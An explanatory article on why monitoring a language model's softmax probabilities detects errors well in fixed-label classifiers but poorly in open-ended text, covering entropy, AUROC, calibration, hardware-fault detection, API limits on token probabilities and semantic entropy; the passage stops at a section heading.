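# Why softmax-output monitoring struggles to detect errors in open-ended text generation by language models

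## Tokens, softmax and what a monitor is asked to detect

Softmax-output monitoring means judging whether a language model's output is wrong from the probabilities the model assigned while producing it. Collecting these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them to generate text. The approach works well in classifiers, which pick one label from a short fixed list. In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Reviriego, Wang and colleagues trained a small second classifier on such values to catch faults in the first. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024), which builds on that scheme, warns that monitoring is harder for free text because of "intrinsic limitations". The first is practical, in that some commercial models do not expose their softmax values. The others come from the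 way the probabilities arise, which is easiest to see by following a model through a few words of a sentence.

### How a language model writes a sentence

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but German words are split into more pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. The model predicts each token from the prefix, which is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far.

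Given a prefix, the model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds something to them, and the vector that a layer leaves at a given position is the hidden state there. After the last layer, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large matrix. The product is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

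$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Softmax gives every token some probability, however absurd the token would be as a continuation. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. A monitor can therefore infer from a high probability that a token's logit was well above the others, but not that the logit itself was high.

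Jurafsky and Martin work through the prefix "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. (Real vocabularies run to well over a hundred thousand, as Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *RETHINKING UNCERTAINTY ESTIMATION IN LLMs*, note.)

| Next token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
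| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The exponentials add up to about 7.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

The system then selects a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Most systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, but they usually sharpen the distribution first by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Anyone using these probabilities to detect errors needs to know the temperature, since the network computed the same logits in all three cases.

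Suppose the model chooses "all". It appends the word to the prefix and runs the computation again on "So long and thanks for all", this time giving "the" a probability of 0.77. This process, called autoregressive decoding, repeats until the model selects a special token that marks the end of the text. Every probability is conditional on the text so far, including the tokens the model has already chosen.

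### What a monitor can read at one step

On each pass through the loop, a monitor has the full probability distribution and the token that the decoder picked from it. Suppose the decoder in the example sampled "the". The simplest measure is the probability of the chosen token, 0.33. Another is the highest probability in the distribution, 0.44, which belongs to "all". The two measures are always equal under greedy decoding but often differ under sampling.

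Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The terms for the four tokens are 0.36, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.20, which add up to an entropy of 1.21. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has an equal share. With four tokens the maximum is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so at 1.21 the probability is very spread out. The maximum for a hundred thousand tokens is 11.5, which makes 1.21 fairly low. Entropy also depends on temperature, and at a temperature of 0.5 the same logits give 0.93.

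Entropy is useful even when the token's own probability is available because, according to *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026), a single probability ignores how likely the other outcomes were. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If five hundred other tokens have 0.001 each, it is 3.80. The chosen token's probability is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish one strong alternative from many weak ones.

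Entropy, however, does not reflect which token the decoder picks. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) points out that entropy describes the distribution before anything is drawn from it. It is therefore 1.21 whether the decoder picks "all" or the much less likely "that", while the probability of the chosen token is 0.44 for "all" and 0.08 for "that".

Researchers also use similar measures. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes the margin between the two most probable tokens (0.11 in the example) and the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is 1.11 for "the" and grows as the token becomes less likely. All of these measures are computed from the same distribution at the same step, so if a mistake leaves no trace in that distribution, no formula can detect it from that step.

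### Kinds of error

The entropy in the example is high because several continuations are plausible, which is not a fault and doesn't show whether "the" would be a mistake. Liang and colleagues make the general point that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so a test has to pick some property of the output that people can check and see how well the score tracks it. People who say they want to detect "errors" differ quite a bit in which properties they mean.

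The most familiar kind of error is factual. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications, which sound factual but can't be verified. Fabrications are harder to grade. A grader can easily check a wrong capital city against a reference answer, but may have no reference for an invented anecdote about an obscure person.

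Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. When a model summarises a document, the summary is judged against the document rather than the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. That summary is both false and unfaithful, but a summary can be one without the other. If the article contains a mistake, a faithful summary repeats it, while a summary that silently corrects it is true but unsupported. The word "hallucination" commonly covers both false and unsupported content.

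Another kind of error is a wrong step in a calculation or an argument. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats these separately from false facts. This makes sense because we check a step by redoing it, not by looking it up. Errors in computer code belong here too. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) counts a program as a failure if it runs without error messages but does not meet its specification.

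Some encouraging evidence suggests that token entropy can help detect errors of this kind. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared valid and invalid segments of models' written reasoning and found that entropy rose sharply where the first mistake appeared and was clearly higher on average across invalid segments. A higher average is not enough to establish a reliable detector, because it does not show how many wrong steps have ordinary entropy.

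Finally, the hardware can fail. A soft error is a temporary fault that flips a stored or computed bit, so the machine no longer runs quite the model its developers trained. The standard of comparison is what the same model would have written on sound hardware. At high fault rates, the output is obvious gibberish. But when Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, injected bit flips into models working on mathematics and programming problems, the corrupted answers at low fault rates were mostly grammatical text with bad reasoning, which looks just like a wrong step from a model running on sound hardware.

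A monitor gets the same few numbers whether its user wants to detect factual errors, departures from a source document, arithmetic mistakes or errors caused by a faulty memory chip. There is no obvious reason why one score should detect all of these equally well. Any of these errors can also be confident, meaning that the model gives the wrong output high probability or repeats it consistently when asked again. Aichberger and colleagues, who favour probability-based scores, concede that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly where the training data were consistent but wrong.

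### How to judge a monitor

To test a monitor, researchers collect a set of outputs, label each one correct or wrong, and compare the labels with the monitor's scores. The results depend on the labelling rule. If the reference answer is "$0.10" and the model wrote "10 cents", the output is wrong under exact string matching but correct if the rule compares meanings. Liang and colleagues complain that papers on uncertainty use different labelling rules and then report their results side by side.

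AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 2.0 and 0.9, and three correct answers have 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The wrong answer at 2.0 ranks above all three correct ones and the wrong answer at 0.9 ranks above two, so the wrong answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

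A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right. For example, about 70% of the outputs given a confidence of 0.7 should be right. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes ECE as the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of outputs grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of outputs in it.

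A score can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If six of ten answers are right, a monitor that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to all ten is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for finding the four wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.5. (Yona and colleagues use this same case.) Another monitor assigns 0.9 to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1.0, because flagging everything below 0.85 catches every error with no false alarms. But it is badly calibrated, since the answers at 0.8 are never right, and its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

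The monitor with the misleading numbers has the less serious defect, because relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 makes it calibrated. Relabelling cannot repair the monitor that outputs 0.6 every time, since all ten answers would still get the same number. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general result that a recalibration which preserves the order of the scores cannot improve the AUROC.

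Opinions differ on whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* holds that ranking is less interpretable and less useful to someone deploying a model, which seems right for a user who wants to know how far to trust an answer marked 0.8. For catching errors, ranking is the limiting factor. It also applies to scores that are not probabilities. An entropy of 1.21, for example, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated until someone maps it to a probability of being correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, a measure of ranking, for a similar reason, since the signals it compares do not share a meaningful numerical scale.

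An AUROC of 0.8 is less good than it sounds. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROCs for separating right from wrong factual answers, several of them from older models such as GPT-4, and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong, and measured how many correct answers it would lose by withholding its most doubtful answers until the error rate fell to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it still lost about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. The exact percentages depend on the distribution of the simulated scores, but the losses are large enough that only a very different distribution would change the conclusion.

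AUROC also does not reflect how common errors are, which makes a large difference in use. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If 250 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it raises 275 alarms, of which 75 are false. If only 10 are wrong, it raises 107 alarms, of which 99 are false.

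## Monitoring a classifier with a fixed set of labels

Softmax monitoring has worked best on classifiers, where softmax gives each label a probability. A handwritten digit classifier, for example, has one probability for each digit from 0 to 9. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple monitor that takes the highest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a warning. Because the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, the score is the probability of its answer.

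### The highest probability as an error detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well this score separates right from wrong outputs in nine tasks. The table gives seven of them. (The other two, which involve sorting texts by subject, both had an AUROC of 0.89.)

| Task | Labels | Wrong outputs | AUROC | Mean highest probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
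| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| News stories by subject | 40 | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 45 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 25 | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

They also tried a measure similar to entropy. Its results closely tracked those of the highest probability, so the choice of formula seems to matter little here.

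These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, although many alarms are still false when errors are rare, as described above. For the digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are genuine over the possible thresholds. It was 48%, against 1.7% for a random detector, so by this average about half the alarms were false even with an AUROC of 0.97.

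The last column of the table is the basis for the paper's warning that the probability can mislead when taken alone. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.86, which is high enough to suggest a correct answer. The monitor still works because right answers usually score even higher, so a user has to know the classifier's typical probabilities to interpret a value of 0.86.

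A calibrated classifier that gave every input 0.9 would also give 0.9 to its wrong answers, so those averages do not prove that the classifier is overconfident. Better evidence comes from giving the digit classifier random noise, which contains no digit. It still gave its top label an average probability of 0.91. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such values to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With ten labels, a logit that leads nine equal rivals by 3 gets a probability of 0.69, and a lead of 4.5 is enough for 0.91. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the classifier cannot give all ten digits a low probability.

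Even so, the noise scored below real digits often enough for an AUROC of 0.90. Across all the tests with unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. Detection was nearly perfect for speech mixed with street or train noise. It was worst for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts, which resemble newspaper text. In another speech experiment, the unfamiliar recordings hardly raised the network's error rate, and the highest probability averaged an AUROC of only 0.80. An extra module that used the network's internal representations averaged 0.97, so those representations contained information about how unfamiliar the input was that was mostly missing from the softmax output.

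### Catching hardware faults

Reviriego and colleagues designed Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) to catch soft errors. CCED uses a second, small classifier that takes all the main model's softmax values as input on every run. They tested it on CLIP and BERT. CLIP matches images with text descriptions, so it can classify an image by picking the closest of several label texts. BERT, a language model, either picked one of six emotions for a sentence or marked where the answer to a question starts and ends in a passage.

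To get training data, the researchers ran each model normally and stored its softmax values. Then they flipped one random bit in one of the model's parameters and ran it again, keeping the new values only if the output had changed, since a flip that leaves the output unchanged does no harm. This gave them 10,000 faulty and 10,000 fault-free samples for each set of images, and 2,000 of each kind for each BERT task. They used these samples to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, with the software's default settings.

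When the forest raises an alarm, CCED reloads the parameters and runs the same input again. Reloading clears a soft error, so the second run gives the output the model would have produced without the fault. If the forest raises the alarm a second time, CCED ignores it and keeps the answer. CCED therefore doesn't correct the model's own mistakes. If CLIP mistakes a cat for a dog on sound hardware, it will still output "dog" after the rerun.

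The designer has to choose how many false alarms to accept. A lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more faults but causes more needless reruns. Reviriego and colleagues fixed the share of needless reruns at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% and measured how many faults the forest caught. The results at 10% were as follows, where ViT and RN50 are a stronger and a weaker image encoder for CLIP:

| Model and task | Softmax values | Accuracy without faults | Faults caught |
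|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| CLIP-ViT, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| CLIP-ViT, mini-ImageNet | 100 | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| CLIP-RN50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.7% | 95.4% |
| CLIP-RN50, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 39.0% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-RN50, mini-ImageNet | 100 | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| BERT, emotions | 6 | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| BERT, finding answers | about 100–200 | 70.4% | 99.3% |

Reviriego and colleagues summarise these results by saying that over 95% of errors are detected when 10% of runs are repeated. This holds for six of the eight rows, but the weaker encoder falls well short when there are 100 labels.

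Their explanation is that an accurate model normally produces one large probability and many tiny ones, while a fault that changes the label tends to leave a noisier pattern. A weak model's ordinary outputs are already noisy, so faults are harder for the forest to distinguish. Accuracy can't fully explain the results, though, because RN50 is about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet, yet the forest catches 95% of faults on the first and 68% on the second. The number of labels doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since BERT does very well with more than 100 softmax values. Both probably matter less than how concentrated the model's softmax distribution is without a fault.

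Suppose that 100 out of a million runs suffer a fault that changes the label. With ViT on mini-ImageNet, the forest catches 95 of them but triggers about 100,000 needless reruns. Allowing 200,000 catches one more. With RN50, the same increase raises the number caught from 68 to 76, which might justify the extra reruns. Running every input twice and comparing the outputs would take a million extra runs. The forest itself adds almost no running time, as it is over a thousand times faster than the model it checks.

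In this example, the monitor raises about a thousand false alarms for every real one. That would be impractical if a person had to investigate each alarm, but here a rerun checks each one automatically. A monitor for factual mistakes can't rely on reruns, because the same model may well repeat the mistake.

### Why it works: four conditions

The classifier's labels are few and fixed, and only one is right for each input. If a digit classifier splits its probability equally between 3 and 8, at least one of those labels must be wrong, so the low top score reflects doubt about the answer. In free text, several next words may be equally good, so a low top score may not reflect such doubt. A short list of labels also makes it easier for a second classifier to learn what normal output looks like from a few thousand examples.

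A classifier also makes only one decision per input, so a monitor has a single distribution to score. Hendrycks and Gimpel had difficulty with a speech recogniser that outputs a sequence of sounds. Because it predicted a blank symbol with high confidence at most time steps, they had to remove the blank's logit before computing the probabilities they used to detect unfamiliar speech. They did not try to separate right from wrong transcripts, because a transcript can be wrong to varying degrees. Part-of-speech tagging also involves a sequence, but each word has its own correct tag, so the task is a series of separate classifications.

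It is just as important that softmax gives probabilities to the same labels that are graded. In digit classification, softmax gives a probability to the label "3", and the grader checks whether the digit is a 3. When a language model writes a sentence, softmax gives probabilities to its words, but the grader checks whether the sentence is true.

Finally, some monitors need access to the whole distribution. CCED feeds every softmax value to its forest, and entropy is also computed from all of them. The highest-probability monitor needs only the largest value.

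A language model can meet all four conditions when it answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose the prompt gives options A to D and asks for the letter alone. The model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20, C 0.08 and D 0.02, and the remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens. Dividing the four values by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.67, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.02, which is what softmax would give if the vocabulary contained only those four letters. The model is then a classifier with four labels. It makes one decision, and the grader marks the same letter that received the probability. This holds less cleanly if the model writes out its reasoning first, since the letter may then just repeat a conclusion the model has already written down.

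Developers use language models as classifiers in the same way. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for users of Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) describes a model that labels a restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral. In the illustrative output, "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98. Dong suggests accepting an answer only above some threshold, such as 90%, and sending cases to a person when the top two labels have similar probabilities. Both uses are sensible. Dong also calls the score a direct measure of the model's confidence, but the experiment with random noise is a good reason to set the threshold from labelled examples rather than assume that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of being correct.

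### What commercial interfaces reveal

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read the full distribution, but customers who use one through a company's interface get only what the company returns.

Customers apparently cannot get token probabilities from OpenAI's most capable models, so they cannot monitor the models' softmax output. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none", which makes the model answer without first working through the problem in hidden text. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting. Neither do the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. The rule about probabilities comes from the GPT-6 guide, but it probably applies to the 6.2 models too. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept "none", so their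 users can get either token probabilities or reasoning, but not both in the same request.

Where probabilities are available, they cover only a short list of tokens. OpenAI's API returns at most 20 top tokens at each position, according to its developer reference page *Create chat completion*. Google's interface had the same limit when Dong described it for Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025.

Users also report missing probabilities in practice. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer found that GPT-5.1 returned no probabilities when its output had to follow a fixed schema, though the older GPT-4.1 returned them. This matters because a schema is a natural way to restrict a model to a list of labels, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Another post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describes GPT-5.4 models returning the chosen token's probability but an empty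 list of alternatives. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a newer Google interface lacks the settings for requesting probabilities. These are individual reports, and some may describe temporary faults.

For a four-option question, a list of the 20 most probable tokens is usually enough. If an option is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token. With 100 labels, at least 80 would be missing, and a detector like CCED's would lose most of its input.

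A monitor that sees only the probabilities of the top twenty tokens also can't calculate the entropy of the whole distribution. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.71 and the next nineteen have 0.01 each, for a total of 0.90. The monitor can work out that 0.10 is left over, but not how many tokens share it. For this same list, the entropy is 1.58 if ten more tokens have 0.01 each, and 2.50 if a hundred thousand tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally.

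When the system samples, the chosen token can fall outside the list, which would happen one time in ten in the example. OpenAI's interface then returns a placeholder of −9999 instead of the log probability. A monitor that averages log probabilities over a 100-token answer has to handle this value separately, because a single placeholder lowers the average by about 100, while a token with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by only 0.07. The monitor can substitute an upper limit on the token's probability, here the twentieth token's 0.01, but the actual probability could be anywhere from just below that limit to almost zero.

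## Free text has no fixed set of answers

A digit classifier has one softmax probability for each answer, but a language model has one for each token, and many different strings of tokens can express the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that the outputs in most machine learning problems are mutually exclusive, so an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. But "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are different outputs with the same meaning, and a grader judges an answer by its meaning.

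### Strings and meanings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model has five possible answers. (The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.)

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | Paris |
| It's Paris | 0.25 | Paris |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.25 | Paris |
| France's capital is Paris | 0.15 | Paris |
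| Lyon | 0.05 | Lyon |

The entropy over the five strings is 1.49 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Over the two meanings it is only 0.20, because the four wordings of "Paris" add up to 0.95. Entropy over strings always splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_c p(c)\,H(\text{wordings of } c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The first part, 0.20, is the uncertainty about which city is the capital. The second part, 0.95 × 1.36 = 1.29, comes entirely from the choice between ways of writing "Paris".

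If the model answers a second question with one of two contradictory words, each with probability 0.5, it will be wrong at least half the time. The entropy of its answers is 0.69 over both strings and meanings, since each meaning has one wording. A monitor that uses entropy over strings therefore ranks the Paris question as more likely to be answered wrongly, and any threshold low enough to flag the second question also flags "Paris". Entropy over meanings ranks the two questions correctly.

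The same problem occurs at a single step. If the five answers in the table begin with different tokens, and each first token nearly determines the rest of its answer, the distribution for the first token has the same five probabilities, and the highest is 0.30. In a digit classifier, a top probability that low would be a strong warning.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty, which is why they suit softmax monitoring so well. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models' probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options. They did not expect good calibration without the list, because "Washington" would compete with "George Washington, the first US president" for the same probability.

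Kuhn and colleagues tested the gap in probability between the two top answers, a measure that naturally suits a list of classes. They used a 13-billion-parameter OPT model to answer questions about passages from the CoQA dataset. The gap's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. They give two likely reasons: the gap ignores how probable the top answer is, and the top two answers may be paraphrases of each other. The gap did somewhat better when they drew the two answers at random instead of searching for the most probable ones, but still trailed the other methods they tried.

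Token probabilities also vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that, in words made of several tokens, the later tokens have higher average certainty than the first, across all five models and four measures compared. This is expected, since few words begin with "photosyn", for example. The paper also sorts tokens into word-like text, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits, and notes that a different mix of these can change a response's average certainty. Two equally correct responses can therefore get different scores because one contains more long words or more punctuation.

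### Several right answers

Adding up paraphrases would fix the Paris example, but some questions have correct answers that differ in meaning. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions about headache pills. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and the other for any over-the-counter drug that treats a headache. For each question, 18 of 20 sampled answers are right. All 18 correct answers to the first question are acetaminophen, so its score based on agreement is 0.9. For the second, 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so the score for acetaminophen is only 0.3. If the two wrong answers to each question match, the entropy over meanings is 0.33 for the first question and 0.90 for the second, although the model is equally accurate on both.

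Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, so widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge involved. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on those with six, but average confidence, measured by agreement between samples, fell from 0.51 to 0.36.

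This is the biggest problem when a monitor has to compare different kinds of question. Entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.79 on the single-answer questions and 0.73 on an equal mix of all four kinds. The problem may be worse for larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the agreement score fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's wider knowledge, which lets it produce more of the correct answers.

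Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of measuring how spread out they are. A model with three good answers at 0.3 each gets 0.9. A model that can't narrow down the answer spreads its probability over many, so the sum over a small sample is low. This raised the AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 of the plain agreement score.

*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) addresses the same problem in translation, summarisation and question answering. One of its scores takes the 100 most probable outputs from a search, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and adds up the squares. The score is 1 when one output has all the probability, 0.33 when three outputs share it equally, and 0.01 when a hundred do. This distinguishes a few favoured outputs from probability spread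 over many, but the score is still higher for one good output than for three.

The results were uneven. On translation between German and English, the new score correlated with translation quality at 0.65 for BART, a small older model, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability. For Flan-T5, another small model, the new score did worse than the average on the same task, at 0.19 compared with 0.37. It didn't help either model on one set of news summaries. Flores and colleagues suspect that 100 outputs may be too few for summarisation, which has a very large number of acceptable texts.

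### What to mark as right or wrong

A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so Flores and colleagues had to correlate confidence with a quality score. They note that calibration has a clear meaning for binary outcomes, but no equally clear one for a translation that gets most of a sentence right.

Longer texts also contain more than one claim. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 fairly obscure people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. On average, a biography had about seven claims, two of them false. Marking a whole biography wrong would also reject its true claims, and a reader could not tell from a single score which claims to check. A monitor could score tokens, sentences, claims or whole passages, and nothing in the softmax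 output indicates which unit to use.

Even short answers can be hard to classify as right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. When they required an exact match instead, the measured accuracy of the same answers on CoQA fell from 82% to 65%, and the AUROC of their own detection method fell from 0.77 to 0.67. On TriviaQA, where reference answers are very short, the stricter rule cut measured accuracy from 51% to 39% but left the AUROC at 0.83.

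### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues' remedy is semantic entropy, which rebuilds a set of classes from the model's own answers. It has four steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with random sampling.
2. A smaller language model checks pairs of answers for mutual entailment. It reads the question with each answer and judges whether the second follows from the first, then whether the first follows from the second. The answers count as equivalent only if both follow. Including the question matters, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing.
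3. A program sorts the answers into groups. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
4. The program adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s), \qquad SE = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Here $s$ is an answer and $c$ a group of answers with the same meaning.

Since the sample doesn't contain every possible answer, the entropy has to be estimated. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the groups' probabilities so that they sum to one. Their discrete version ignores these probabilities and counts the answers in each group instead. If nine answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, the groups get 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. The discrete version performed about as well and needs only the text, so it also works through commercial interfaces that return no token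 probabilities.

Ten samples give a rough but often good enough estimate of semantic entropy. In the Paris example, the true value is 0.20, but the estimate is zero if all ten answers mean Paris. The chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. For the question with two equally likely answers, the chance that all ten agree is only 0.2%. The estimate will therefore usually be zero for the first question and nearly always be above zero for the second.

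Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on an OPT model with 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions from each of CoQA and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, ten answers to a question contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's main answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic problems. They asked for answers in complete sentences. The table compares semantic entropy with entropy over strings. In all four rows, the string entropy uses each answer's log probability divided by its length in tokens.

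| Test | Typical answer | AUROC, strings | AUROC, meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, TriviaQA | Word or short phrase | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Kuhn and colleagues, CoQA | Short or medium phrase | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, one correct answer | Name or short phrase | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, average of 30 combinations | Sentence | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The improvement is largest for full sentences, as expected, because a sentence can be paraphrased in far more ways than a name. The studies also differ in their models and graders, so the comparison is only suggestive. Semantic entropy may not be worth using for short answers. On Wang and colleagues' single-answer questions, a score computed from the token probabilities of one answer reached 0.81, slightly better than semantic entropy.

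Semantic entropy also depends on how well the entailment model groups answers by meaning. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 pairs of answers by hand for each dataset, the model was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. It was right on only 61% of 100 CoQA cases sampled at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense. At high temperatures on CoQA, entropy over strings did better than semantic entropy.

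Some pairs of answers are hard to classify at any temperature. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. A looser rule, which Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, would group these answers together because it treats two answers as equivalent if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But "1998" would also match "3 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998", so the groups could depend on which answer the program processed first.

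Most of the added computation comes from generating the extra answers, because ten samples mean writing roughly ten times as much text. The entailment checks add less, since the checking model is small and compares each answer with only one member of each group. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, a co-author of both papers, called the added computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That seems fair for a medical question but less so for routine conversation.

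Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy. Random samples often repeat the same answer, so *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) proposes generating answers that deliberately differ in meaning, and reports better error detection on several question-answering tasks. Other researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, which removes the need for samples when the monitor is in use.

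### Applying it to longer passages

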